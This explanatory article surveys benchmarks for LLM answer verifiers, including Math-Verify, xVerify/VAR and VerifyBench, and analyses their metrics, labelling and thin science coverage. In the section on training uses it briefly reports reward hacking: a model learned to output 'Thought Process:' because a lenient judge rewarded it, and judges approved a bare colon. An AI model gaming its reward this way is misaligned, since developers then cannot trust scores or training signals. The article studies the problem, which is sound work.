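# Benchmarks for checking LLM answers against reference solutions, and the sciences they leave out

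## How an answer is checked against a reference, and how the checker is tested

An answer verifier is a program or language model that decides whether a large language model (LLM) has answered a question correctly. It compares the response with a reference answer already known to be right (many papers call this the "gold answer"). Developers use verifiers to score models on benchmarks and to reward them during training. Verifiers make mistakes, so since 2025 several research groups have published verification benchmarks, which are sets of questions, reference answers and responses that people have marked. Anyone can run a verifier on such a set and count how often it agrees with the human marks.

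If a question asks for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, the reference answer might be 1/2, and three responses might end in 0.5, 50% and 0.49. A person with the answer key would accept 0.5 and 50% and reject 0.49. A program that compares characters would reject all three, because none of them matches the string "1/2". A program that converts answers to decimals would accept 0.5, but it would accept 50% only if someone had written a rule for the percent sign. Whether it accepts 0.49 depends on the rounding margin. That answer is 2% too low, so the program would accept it with a 5% margin, which might suit a rough physical estimate.

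### Finding the answer, then comparing it

Checking an answer takes two steps, which *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines as functions. The extraction function collects the candidate answers in a response, scores each for how well it fits the question, and keeps the best. A long response may contain several candidates, such as intermediate results or a first attempt that the model later withdraws. The equivalence function returns 1 if the chosen candidate means the same as the reference and 0 if it doesn't. It receives only that candidate from the response, so it can't correct an extraction error.

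Extraction fails more often than one might think. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), a widely used public ranking of open models required answers to its hardest mathematics problems to end with one fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A response that ended "So it's 1/9" yielded nothing, and counted as wrong. When the company replaced the checker in February 2025 and re-scored all 3,751 models, the average model gained 61 problems out of 1,324, or 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models typically put the answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that the old checker could not read. The models themselves were the same as before. (Some of the gain came from better parsing and comparison, not only better extraction.)

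Checkers can also misjudge whether two answers are equivalent. The old leaderboard checker treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and could not read "100%". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two equivalent pairs that hand-written rules tend to miss: 0.5π and 90° in geometry, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a case where the reference is a list of ten integers and the response puts five of them in one box and five in another. It reports that one rule-based checker accepted this response and two others rejected it.

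Whether two answers count as equivalent sometimes depends on the question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that if a question asks for an expression in simplest form, an unsimplified answer is wrong even if it equals the reference. They also note that a reference may list several valid answers, of which a response needs to match only one. A verifier therefore needs to see the question as well as the two answers.

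### Rule-based and model-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier does both steps with fixed rules or symbolic algebra. The one that turns up most often in this literature is Math-Verify, a free Python library from Hugging Face. piwheels' *math-verify* dates its first release to 21 January 2025 and version 0.9.0 to 10 January 2026. The tool's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, sets out how it works:

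1. It searches the response with a series of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and tries later matches before earlier ones.
2. It converts the match into an object in SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, repairing malformed LaTeX on the way. Here 50% becomes 0.5.
3. It compares this object with the reference: as text, then by structure (a + b against b + a), then as numbers within a set precision, and by simplifying the difference of the two to see whether it comes to zero.

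On the coin question, Math-Verify should therefore pass 0.5 and 50% and fail 0.49, unless the user has set the precision very loosely. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, the tool accepts the interval (1, 2) as a response, but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality by default. The developers chose this so that a model asked to solve an inequality can't get credit for copying it out.

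One of the library's rules removes units, so "10 cm" becomes 10. This seldom causes errors in a mathematics exam, but it can in the sciences. The checker would reject 180 minutes when the reference answer is 3 hours, because 180 and 3 differ, and accept 10 m when the reference is 10 cm, because both become 10.

Rule-based verifiers rarely pass wrong answers, but they reject many correct ones. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected model responses, had GPT-4o label them, and checked its labels against human judgments on 1,000 examples. They then ran three rule-based verifiers, including Math-Verify, on the responses of one strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. On a collection of general science questions,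 Math-Verify accepted only 47% of the correct answers, which suggests that a tool built for mathematics may not work well in other subjects.

Settings matter nearly as much as the choice of tool. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection is an error. Four rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were Math-Verify, set once to read LaTeX and once to read plain expressions, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation, such as a final full stop, caused 93.0% of the failures. Xin also found a checker that accepts wrong answers. Its tolerance is one part in ten thousand, so it accepts every answer that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, though it rejects all such answers below that.

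A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the response and gives a verdict. It may be a general model with a suitable prompt, or a smaller one trained for the job, such as the xVerify and CompassVerifier models. It can match "one hundred" with 100, 180 minutes with 3 hours, or two names for the same compound, without a separate rule for each. However, it can be unreliable. According to Liu and colleagues, general models need frequent prompt changes from task to task and are liable to misjudge answers because they hallucinate.

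Model-based verifiers also tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on the mathematics set MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while an LLM produced 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. Some LLM judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. The survey also includes an exception, a trained reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

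One compromise is to run the rules first and send only the responses they reject to a model. Huang and colleagues found that this method accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

### What a benchmark item contains

Each item in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) consists of a question, a reference answer, one response, and a label that records whether the response is correct. For the coin question, an item might include the reference 1/2, the full response ending in 50%, and the label "correct". The verifier receives everything except the label. The researchers compare its verdict with the label for a thousand items or more.

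Liu and colleagues add a third label, "invalid", for incomplete or repetitive responses, refusals and faulty questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, give the verifier either the whole response or only the answer extracted from it. This separates problems comparing the answer with the reference from problems finding the answer in the response.

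Most older benchmarks for reward models (models that score responses during training) instead give two responses to each question, one better than the other, and test whether the reward model scores the better one higher. Suppose it gives 0.9 to the response ending in 0.5 and 0.8 to the one ending in 0.49. It gets full marks because the ranking is right. But if a training run rewards any response that scores above 0.7, it rewards both. A test whose items each have one response and one label can detect this problem, which a ranking test misses.

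Verification against a reference also does not check the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right answer of 1/2 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. Checking each step is a separate task, process verification, which Liu and colleagues describe as less common in evaluation because it is unstable and expensive. Proofs have no final answer to match, and both Yan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues left proof questions out. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests the checking of whole proofs, records errors such as a verifier rejecting a valid argument for using closed intervals instead of open ones.

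### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Suppose a verifier judges 100 responses, of which 40 are truly correct and 60 are not.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Truly incorrect | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 4 are false negatives and the 12 are false positives. Five measures come out of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all responses that the verifier judges correctly: (36 + 48) / 100 = 84%.
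- Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct: 36 / 48 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of truly correct responses that the verifier accepts: 36 / 40 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that it rejects: 48 / 60 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 81.8%.

Another verifier might accept no wrong answers but reject 16 of the 40 correct ones. Its accuracy would also be 84%, with 100% precision and specificity, 60% recall and an F1 of 75%. Judged by accuracy alone, the two verifiers are equally good, although the first is lenient and the second strict. Model-based verifiers are often lenient and rule-based ones strict. The two F1 scores differ, but F1 doesn't count the 48 wrong answers that the lenient verifier correctly rejected. Accuracy, precision and F1 also change with the base rate, the share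 of responses that are truly correct (here 40%), even when recall and specificity stay fixed.

Some verifiers return no verdict on part of the input, because the program crashes or the model writes something other than a judgment. One of the checkers that Xin tested returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and was right every time it did. Its score is 87.3% if the researcher counts missing verdicts as errors and 100% if the researcher excludes them, so a report should give both.

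### Where verifiers are used

In evaluation, the verifier's verdicts are used to calculate the benchmark score, and the leaderboard episode shows how much that score can depend on the verifier. In training, the verdict becomes the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. The model in training writes several responses to one question, the verifier scores each as 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

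If the three coin responses form a group, a correct verifier gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The response ending in 50% then gets a value of about +0.71, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. If the verifier can't parse percentages, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the same response gets about −0.71, so the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

False positives can do more damage, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which the LLM judge accepted certain stock openings, and 94.26% of the model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". A better verifier can still help. Huang and colleagues got an average score 2.3 points higher on mathematics benchmarks when they trained with a verifier that combined rules and a model instead of one that used rules alone.

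### The five benchmarks

Five verification benchmarks appeared within six months of each other:

- April 2025: VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning), by Chen and colleagues, which sorts its questions by answer format.
- May 2025: VerifyBench, with a harder companion, VerifyBench-Hard, by Yan and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Meituan, on general, logical and mathematical reasoning.
- July 2025: VerifyBench, by Li and colleagues at Peking University and Ant Group, on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.
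- August 2025: VerifierBench, by Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Macau, with science as one category of four.
- September 2025: SCI-VerifyBench, by Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, on the same four subjects as Li and colleagues plus general scientific questions.

The two VerifyBenches are unrelated, but Zheng and colleagues confuse them in their review of earlier work, crediting each one to the other's authors. A third benchmark, Principia VerifyBench, is a separate set of 168 items in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). A score "on VerifyBench" therefore means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used.

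## VAR: a test set sorted by answer format (April 2025)

Chen and colleagues built VAR mainly to train xVerify, a series of small language models meant to judge the long responses of reasoning models. No existing dataset suited the task. VAR therefore has a large training set and two test sets, which may be why Zheng and colleagues left it out when they compared their benchmark with earlier ones.

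The researchers took questions from 24 existing datasets, mostly in English or Chinese, and had 19 LLMs answer them. The models ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and five were reasoning models. The eight prompt versions differed in whether they included five worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or required a fixed closing sentence. This produced 191,600 responses, about a quarter of which went into VAR. The researchers then added altered copies of some items (data augmentation).

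| Set | Source datasets | Models answering | Items before augmentation | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 | 15 | 36,941 | 43,204 |
| Test | the same 17 | the same 15 | 5,194 | 6,122 |
| Generalization | 7 others | all 19 | 5,366 | 6,468 |

These are counts of responses, and there are far fewer different questions. For example, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30 questions but supplies 1,333 training items and 186 test items.

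### Four formats, and where the science is

VAR has four answer formats. Multiple-choice items have labelled options. Math answers are numbers or expressions, short answers are names, dates or phrases, and classification answers are labels from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review.

| Format | Sources in the training and test sets | Sources in the generalization set | Test items | Generalization items |
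|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | CMMLU, GPQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro | C-Eval, MMLU-Redux | 1,663 | 1,796 |
| Math | AIME 2024, AMC23, CMATH, GSM8K, MATH, MGSM, OlympiadBench | LiveMathBench | 2,331 | 1,948 |
| Short answer | CHID, C-SimpleQA, DROP, FRAMES | ARC, SimpleQA | 1,157 | 1,435 |
| Classification | AgNews, CLUEWSC | Amazon, CMNLI | 971 | 1,289 |

At least eight of the 24 sources contain science, and six of those eight are multiple choice. GPQA contains professional-level multiple-choice science questions, according to *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning* (2025). He, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *OlympiadBench* that the physics questions in MMLU and C-Eval are also multiple choice. MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux derive from MMLU, and CMMLU is a Chinese collection of the same kind. The other two are OlympiadBench and ARC, a set of school science questions that VAR counts as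 short answer. Trivia sets such as SimpleQA also touch on science, but the example Chen and colleagues print asks only for the year a pharmacologist won an award.

Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what makes a scientific answer hard to check. If the reference answer to a chemistry question is "(B)", the verifier has to find the chosen option in the response and match it to B. It doesn't have to determine whether two formulas stand for the same compound, because the options already fix how each answer is written.

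VAR includes free-form physics questions but counts them as math, a category that Chen and colleagues define as covering answers "in mathematics and physics". The only math source that includes physics is OlympiadBench, by He and colleagues, which has 6,142 mathematics problems and 2,334 physics problems from olympiads and Chinese college entrance exams. All but 376 of the physics problems come with images, which most of VAR's models can't read. VAR uses 2,679 OlympiadBench questions, so if Chen and colleagues kept only questions without images, at most 14% of these are physics. At that share, about 110 of the 6,122 test items would be physics, or less than 2%, and a verifier could fail on all of them and still do well on math. Chen and colleagues don't report the actual number of physics items or a separate score for them, and they don't report either for chemistry or biology.

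### How the items got their labels

GPT-4o labelled every item twice, with two prompts. In the training set, people then checked the harder math problems and any item on which the two rounds disagreed. In the test and generalization sets, people labelled every item.

The results also include GPT-4o as a verifier, using a step-by-step prompt almost identical to the first labelling prompt. It agreed with the final labels on 96.95% of test items, so without the human check, labels from GPT-4o alone would probably have been wrong about 3% of the time. Similar errors may remain in the training set where both labelling rounds produced the same wrong label and nobody checked it.

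Eight annotators, six with bachelor's degrees and two with master's degrees, worked for 15 days. The test and generalization sets alone come to at least 88 items per person per day. Annotators who lacked the subject knowledge to judge an answer could skip it and leave it to "more qualified annotators". Chen and colleagues don't say what subjects any of the annotators had studied.

Some of the annotation rules would cause trouble in the sciences. Short answers such as names, places and dates require "strict string matching". Read literally, this makes "ascorbic acid" wrong when the reference is "vitamin C", so a verifier loses a point for accepting it even though the two are the same substance. Math answers must be mathematically equivalent to the reference, with no allowance for rounding. OlympiadBench's scoring program, by contrast, has an adjustable error margin for physics problems.

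### The formal definition of equivalence

Chen and colleagues define equivalence for three kinds of content, any of which an answer may contain:

- Mathematical: the function repairs small syntax errors, unifies the notation, simplifies the algebra and makes physical units consistent. The two answers match if the results are identical. (Taken literally, the formula repairs the syntax last, after simplifying the algebra.)
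- Natural language: the function gives the two texts a similarity score, and they match if the score reaches a threshold τ.
- Symbolic: the function standardizes character encoding, fonts and the symbols of a particular field. The answers match if the results are identical.

A final formula combines the three comparisons:

ψ(response, reference) = 1 if ψ_math = 1 and ψ_language = 1 and ψ_symbol = 1, and 0 otherwise.

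All three parts have to match, which is sensible for an answer that mixes kinds of content. If the reference is "5 electrons" and the response is "5 protons", the numbers match but the words don't, so the formula rejects the response, provided the threshold is high enough to separate the two words. If the conditions were joined with "or", the formula would accept it.

The formula fails when the same content appears in different parts of the reference and the response. Suppose the reference is 100 and the response is "one hundred". Chen and colleagues use this pair to show where rule-based tools fail. The reference has only a mathematical part and the response has only a language part, but the definition doesn't specify how to treat a missing part. If a missing part counts as a mismatch, the formula rejects "one hundred". If it counts as a match, the formula accepts "one hundred" but also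 "two hundred", since it never compares the number with the words. The same problem arises in chemistry when one answer is H₂SO₄ and the other is "sulfuric acid".

This matters less in practice because xVerify is a model-based verifier and doesn't compute the formula. Its prompt says that mathematically equivalent answers in different formats are correct, and that answers to questions without options must match the reference in content and meaning. The prompt has no rule about units, rounding or alternative names, so what xVerify accepts in those cases depends on the underlying model's earlier training and on the examples in VAR.

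### Equivalent answers, for math only

For math items, VAR includes answers that GPT-4o deliberately rewrote, with 3 to 5 equivalent versions of the reference answer and of the final answers in responses. Two examples in the prompt show changes of notation. One turns 2700 into 2.7 × 10³, 2700.0 and "Two thousand seven hundred", and the other turns π/2 − 2α into 0.5 * pi − 2 * alpha. The only example with a unit is 2700 feet, and all five of its rewrites are still in feet, although the formal definition has a step for units.

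For the other formats, the alterations change how the answer is presented, but do not produce a second correct way to write a scientific answer. The researchers relabelled multiple-choice options from letters to Arabic or Roman numerals, and added or removed irrelevant options. They also varied the closing sentence, using 20 phrasings, 18 ways of wrapping the answer in symbols and 5 kinds of separator.

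It isn't clear how many rewritten math answers VAR contains. Augmentation added 6,263 items to the training set, which has 6,264 altered multiple-choice items, so the math rewrites seem to have added nothing to the total. They may have replaced original items. In the test set, 844 of the 928 added items are altered multiple-choice items.

### xVerify's results

Chen and colleagues used VAR to train 14 versions of xVerify, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from models in five families. All 14 score above 95% in both accuracy and F1 on both sets. The table shows three of them, with GPT-4o (using the step-by-step prompt) and Math-Verify for comparison. All figures are percentages.

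| Verifier | Test: accuracy | Test: F1 | Generalization: accuracy | Generalization: F1 | Generalization, math only: accuracy | Generalization, math only: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 65.91 | 45.64 | 55.53 | 16.10 | 87.68 | 64.18 |
| GPT-4o | 96.95 | 96.85 | 95.92 | 95.79 | 94.71 | 88.34 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 96.85 | 96.69 | 95.53 | 95.29 | 91.94 | 80.00 |
| xVerify-7B-I | 97.50 | 97.41 | 96.37 | 96.22 | 94.87 | 87.86 |
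| xVerify-32B-I | 97.40 | 97.32 | 96.60 | 96.50 | 95.59 | 90.09 |

Training on VAR raised the test-set accuracy of the model behind xVerify-0.5B-I from 66.71% to roughly that of GPT-4o. The comparison with Math-Verify is less informative, because more than half the items are option letters, phrases and category labels, which a mathematics library isn't designed to read. On math items alone, Math-Verify's accuracy is 86.70% in the test set and 87.68% in the generalization set.

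A high overall score can also conceal many errors in math. xVerify-0.5B-I has an overall accuracy of 95.53% on the generalization set, but it rejects at least 19% of the correct math answers. This follows from the accuracy and F1 in the math columns, which together give the share of items that a verifier correctly accepts: F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)), where e is the share of items it gets wrong. xVerify-32B-I correctly accepts 20.0% of the math items, so at least a fifth of the responses must be correct, while xVerify-0.5B-I correctly accepts only 16.1%. Adding all of xVerify-32B-I's errors to its 20.0% gives an upper limit of about 24% correct responses, so a verifier that rejected every math response would have an accuracy of at least 75%.

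Chen and colleagues also ran two xVerify models without showing them the questions. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both sets, which they take as evidence that the models are robust. But the small drop also suggests that few VAR questions contain information needed for grading, such as a request for a particular unit or for an expression in simplest form.

xVerify did slightly better than Math-Verify as a source of training rewards. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.0% on seven benchmarks after reinforcement learning with xVerify-7B-I, compared with 72.2% with Math-Verify and 54.6% without this training. Results were mixed on GPQA, the only one of the seven devoted to science. Qwen2.5-7B did better with Math-Verify (41.2% against 39.6%), while Llama3.1-8B did better with xVerify (34.4% against 32.4%). The test used 250 GPQA questions, so those gaps amount to four or five questions.

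### What the generalization set varies

The generalization set adds seven datasets and four models that were absent from xVerify's training data. xVerify's scores drop by at most 1.6 points, which is good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar questions and the writing styles of other models. However, some questions may appear in both the training and generalization sets, because the latter includes MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of questions from MMLU, which is in the training set.

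The generalization set has the same four kinds of answers as before, and less free-form science with numbers or formulas than the test set. All 1,948 of its math items come from LiveMathBench. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), the paper that introduced LiveMathBench, lists its sources as mathematics olympiads, other mathematics competitions and mock college entrance exams, with no physics. VAR draws on at most 283 LiveMathBench questions, many of them the same problem in English and Chinese. The 807 ARC items are school-level science questions answered in a few everyday words. No source in the set specializes in converted units, chemical formulas or alternative names for a substance, so a score above 95% is weak evidence about how xVerify handles them. xVerify-8B-I scored 96.49% on the generalization set and 90.03% on the four-science benchmark of Li and colleagues.

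## VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard: general, logical and mathematical reasoning (May 2025)

Unlike VAR, Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench is only for testing verifiers, particularly those that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. It has a balanced main set of 2,000 items and a second set, VerifyBench-Hard, of 1,000 items on which strong models disagreed.

The scores changed after the original version of 25 May 2025. The February 2026 version, which Yan and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR, gives very different scores for Math-Verify and a much higher top score on the Hard set.

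### Building the main set

The researchers collected questions with reference answers from 41 sources: 4 for general reasoning, 21 for logical reasoning and 16 for mathematical reasoning. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to sort the questions into four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and strings (words or phrases). They dropped questions that fit none of these types, such as proofs and open-ended questions, and drew 2,000 of each type at random.

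Next, 22 models each answered all 8,000 questions once, producing 176,000 responses. Llama-3.3-70B marked them, and for each question the researchers picked two responses it had marked correct and two it had marked incorrect. At least two people independently labelled each selected response, and a third settled disagreements. The February 2026 version describes the annotators as students who work on LLM reasoning, so they weren't chosen for knowledge of chemistry or biology. Finally, the researchers cut the set to 250 questions per answer type, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

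| | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 1,000 | 945 |
| Responses | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct / incorrect | 1,000 / 1,000 | 291 / 709 |
| Numbers | 500 | 252 |
| Expressions | 500 | 88 |
| Multiple choice | 500 | 430 |
| Strings | 500 | 230 |
| General reasoning | 404 | 303 |
| Logical reasoning | 498 | 315 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1,098 | 382 |

Because the main set is balanced, a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses will score about 50%. The way responses were selected may partly explain why Llama-3.3-70B scores only 83.25% as a verifier, well below the much smaller Qwen3-4B (92.00%). If only one of the 22 responses to a question is wrong and Llama marks two as wrong, at least one of those marks is a mistake, and both responses go to the annotators. The set may therefore contain more of Llama's errors than a random sample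 would.

### Science under other names

None of the three domains is a natural science, but general reasoning and mathematics both include science questions. General reasoning has 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 10,000 from NaturalReasoning, which both cover the sciences along with other subjects. Mathematics includes the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. The logic domain's name is also an unreliable guide to its contents. One of its sources is HellaSwag, a commonsense test, although Yan and colleagues list commonsense reasoning among the things their benchmark lacks.

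The two general collections make up 12,000 of the 23,031 general questions in the original pool. If the final items kept that proportion, about 210 of the 2,000 items in the main set would come from them, and not all of those would be about science. GPQA would add only a few. The true number could be quite different, because the researchers sampled by answer type. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 316 of the Hard items, says that each item records its source, so it should be possible to count them. The May 2025 version breaks scores down by answer type and has no separate score for any science.

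The answer types were also designed with mathematics in mind. Numbers have eight subtypes, including complex numbers, angles and numbers in bases other than ten, but none is for quantities with physical units. Expressions can be formulas, equations, intervals, sets or matrices. A chemical formula or compound name would probably have to count as a string, a type that also includes answers such as "No, it cannot happen" to a chess puzzle. Zheng and colleagues note that neither set includes deliberately rewritten equivalent answers, so an alternative form appears only where a model happened to write one.

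Papers that use these benchmarks can make the coverage look wider than it is. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) tests on VerifyBench, VerifyBench-Hard and SCI-VerifyBench, and describes the three together as covering mathematics, science, commonsense knowledge and general reasoning. Most of the science is presumably in SCI-VerifyBench.

The prompt for LLM judges also makes the results harder to apply to science. It opens by describing every question as a "math problem", and it includes an instruction to ignore "irrelevant details such as units, symbols, whether or not to approximate". A model that follows this instruction will make the same unit errors as Math-Verify. These errors probably matter little on a benchmark with few physical quantities, but they could be serious in a physics course.

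The instruction about approximation is too simple even for mathematics. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The two differ if the question asks for an exact value, but a grader could accept either in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π.

### Scores by answer type

The May 2025 version tests Math-Verify and 17 LLM judges on the main set. These are some of the results, as percentages of items judged correctly:

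| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Strings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 83.60 | 72.00 | 19.40 | 8.60 | 45.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.80 | 77.80 | 88.40 | 78.00 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.20 | 91.60 | 93.60 | 87.60 | 92.00 |
| GPT-4o | 94.80 | 90.20 | 96.80 | 90.80 | 93.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.60 | 94.00 | 99.00 | 92.60 | 95.80 |

Math-Verify's 45.90% is lower than random guessing would get, and it scored only 8.60% on strings, judging 43 of 500 items correctly. Half of those items are incorrect responses, so rejecting everything would have scored 50%. To score 8.60%, Math-Verify must have been marked wrong on at least 207 of the 250 incorrect responses. A tool known for being strict is unlikely to have accepted that many. It probably returned no verdict on most strings, and the researchers probably counted a missing verdict as an error.

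In the February 2026 version, Math-Verify's overall score on the same set is 66.95%, which would be consistent with counting missing verdicts as rejections. Zhao and colleagues repeat this newer figure. Math-Verify's 83.60% on numerical answers is far above either overall score, and is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to check such answers.

The LLM judges tend to make more mistakes on expressions and strings than on numbers and multiple choice. In the May 2025 version's finer breakdown, GPT-4o is right on 78.12% of equations, 84.62% of algebraic formulas and 85.26% of strings that need a comparison of meaning. Qwen3-32B does better on all three, but equations are its weakest subtype too, at 87.50%. The percentages imply that there are only 64 equation items, so GPT-4o misjudged 14.

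Yan and colleagues found that, on the items that most often caused errors, models frequently misunderstood what the question required. Models rejected lists of values because the order differed from the reference, even where order didn't matter. They also rejected unsimplified expressions that looked unlike the reference, without working out whether the two were equal. The items that revealed these weaknesses come mainly from mathematics, but the weaknesses are relevant to science because physics answers are often equations or formulas.

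In one experiment, a verifier with a higher VerifyBench score also selected better training data. The researchers had a model write 64 solutions to each question in two mathematics training sets, kept only those that a verifier accepted, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. They did this separately with three verifiers, which had scored 73.05%, 81.10% and 92.00% on VerifyBench. On three mathematics tests, the model trained with the best verifier consistently beat the one trained with the worst. The result is encouraging, but the experiment covered only three verifiers and no science questions.

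### Taking the reference away

Yan and colleagues also ran 12 of the judges on the main set without the reference answers. In the May 2025 version, Qwen3-32B dropped from 95.80% to 78.90%. Ten others lost between 5.6 and 19.0 percentage points, and Llama-3.2-1B, which was already below chance, gained slightly.

A judge without a reference has to solve the question or find a flaw in the response, so some loss was to be expected. One could just as naturally ask why the judges still did so well.

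Qwen3-32B's 78.90% without the reference is almost 29 points above guessing, so it can judge many of these items from its own knowledge. Its score with the reference may depend partly on that knowledge too. On a science question that the model can't solve, it could only compare the answer with the reference, and might do worse than its VerifyBench score suggests.

Knowing the correct answer can also lower a verifier's score. In one example from Yan and colleagues, the question is how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The correct answer is 12 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and their negatives). The reference solution counts six positive and six negative integers but gives 6 as its final answer. The response gives 12 and is labeled "False". The label follows the rules, since the response doesn't match the reference, but a verifier that does the arithmetic and accepts 12 loses a point.

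The questions were also hard for reward models that work without references. Four general reward models scored the correct response higher than the incorrect one on 62.40% to 69.60% of the questions. The same four score between 88.50% and 93.33% on RewardBench, an older ranking test. The best of the reward models specialized in mathematics reached 78.00% on VerifyBench.

### Choosing items by disagreement

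Most LLM judges with more than a few billion parameters score above 90% on the main set, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Labelling more random items would be a slow way to find hard ones: if a verifier is right 95% of the time, people have to label 1,000 items to find 50 of its mistakes. For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues therefore let models do the searching:

1. They had 18 open models answer the collected questions, which gave about 1.45 million responses. They left out closed models because of the cost.
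2. Five models that had done well on the main set judged the responses: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B.
3. The researchers kept only the responses on which two of the five disagreed with the other three, and sampled 2,000 of them across domains and sources.
4. At least two people labelled each one, as before. After removing unsuitable items, the researchers had 1,000.

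The method needs no labels until the last step, when annotators label cases where at least two strong judges must be wrong. However, this selection also determines much of the result. When five judges split two against three, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on the selected items must be between 40% and 60%, however good they are on ordinary responses.

In the May 2025 version, the five filter models average 91.1% on the main set and 60.6% on the Hard set. The Hard average is slightly higher than would be possible if the models had repeated their verdicts from the filtering, so some verdicts must have changed in the final test. Some of the disagreement was probably due to chance and disappeared when the models judged the same response again.

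### Reading a score on the Hard set

These results also come from the May 2025 version, in percent:

| Verifier | Used as a filter | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Strings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | no | 76.19 | 82.95 | 8.37 | 10.43 | 32.50 |
| Llama-4-Scout | yes | 48.02 | 39.77 | 46.98 | 55.22 | 48.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 54.37 | 45.45 | 60.70 | 47.39 | 54.70 |
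| Qwen3-32B | yes | 69.05 | 81.82 | 68.14 | 77.83 | 71.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 71.03 | 62.50 | 75.58 | 71.74 | 72.40 |
| GPT-4o | no | 71.43 | 65.91 | 75.35 | 71.30 | 72.60 |

Yan and colleagues give 72.4% as the highest accuracy, but their table lists GPT-4o at 72.60%. The February 2026 version still gives 72.4% in its text, although the highest score in its table is now 87.9%. Zhao and colleagues list 87.9% as CompassVerifier-32B's score and report 92.43% for their own system.

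Only 291 of the 1,000 responses in the Hard set are correct, so a verifier that rejected every one would score 70.9%, compared with 50% on the balanced main set. Just four of the 17 LLM judges in the May 2025 version did better than that 70.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers. It gives strict verifiers an advantage that they wouldn't have on the main set. In the February 2026 version, Math-Verify scored 76.0%, which is higher than GPT-4o's 72.60% but only 5.1 points better than rejecting everything.

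Comparisons between models on the Hard set are also uneven. The filter picks out responses that at least two of its five models misjudged, which lowers those five models' scores more than other models' scores. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen3-4B by 3.8 points on the main set and loses to it by 0.6 on the Hard set, but that doesn't show that the smaller model is better at difficult cases. The filter may also favor Math-Verify, which scores higher than all 17 LLM judges on the Hard set's numbers and expressions, because those items were chosen for giving LLMs trouble.

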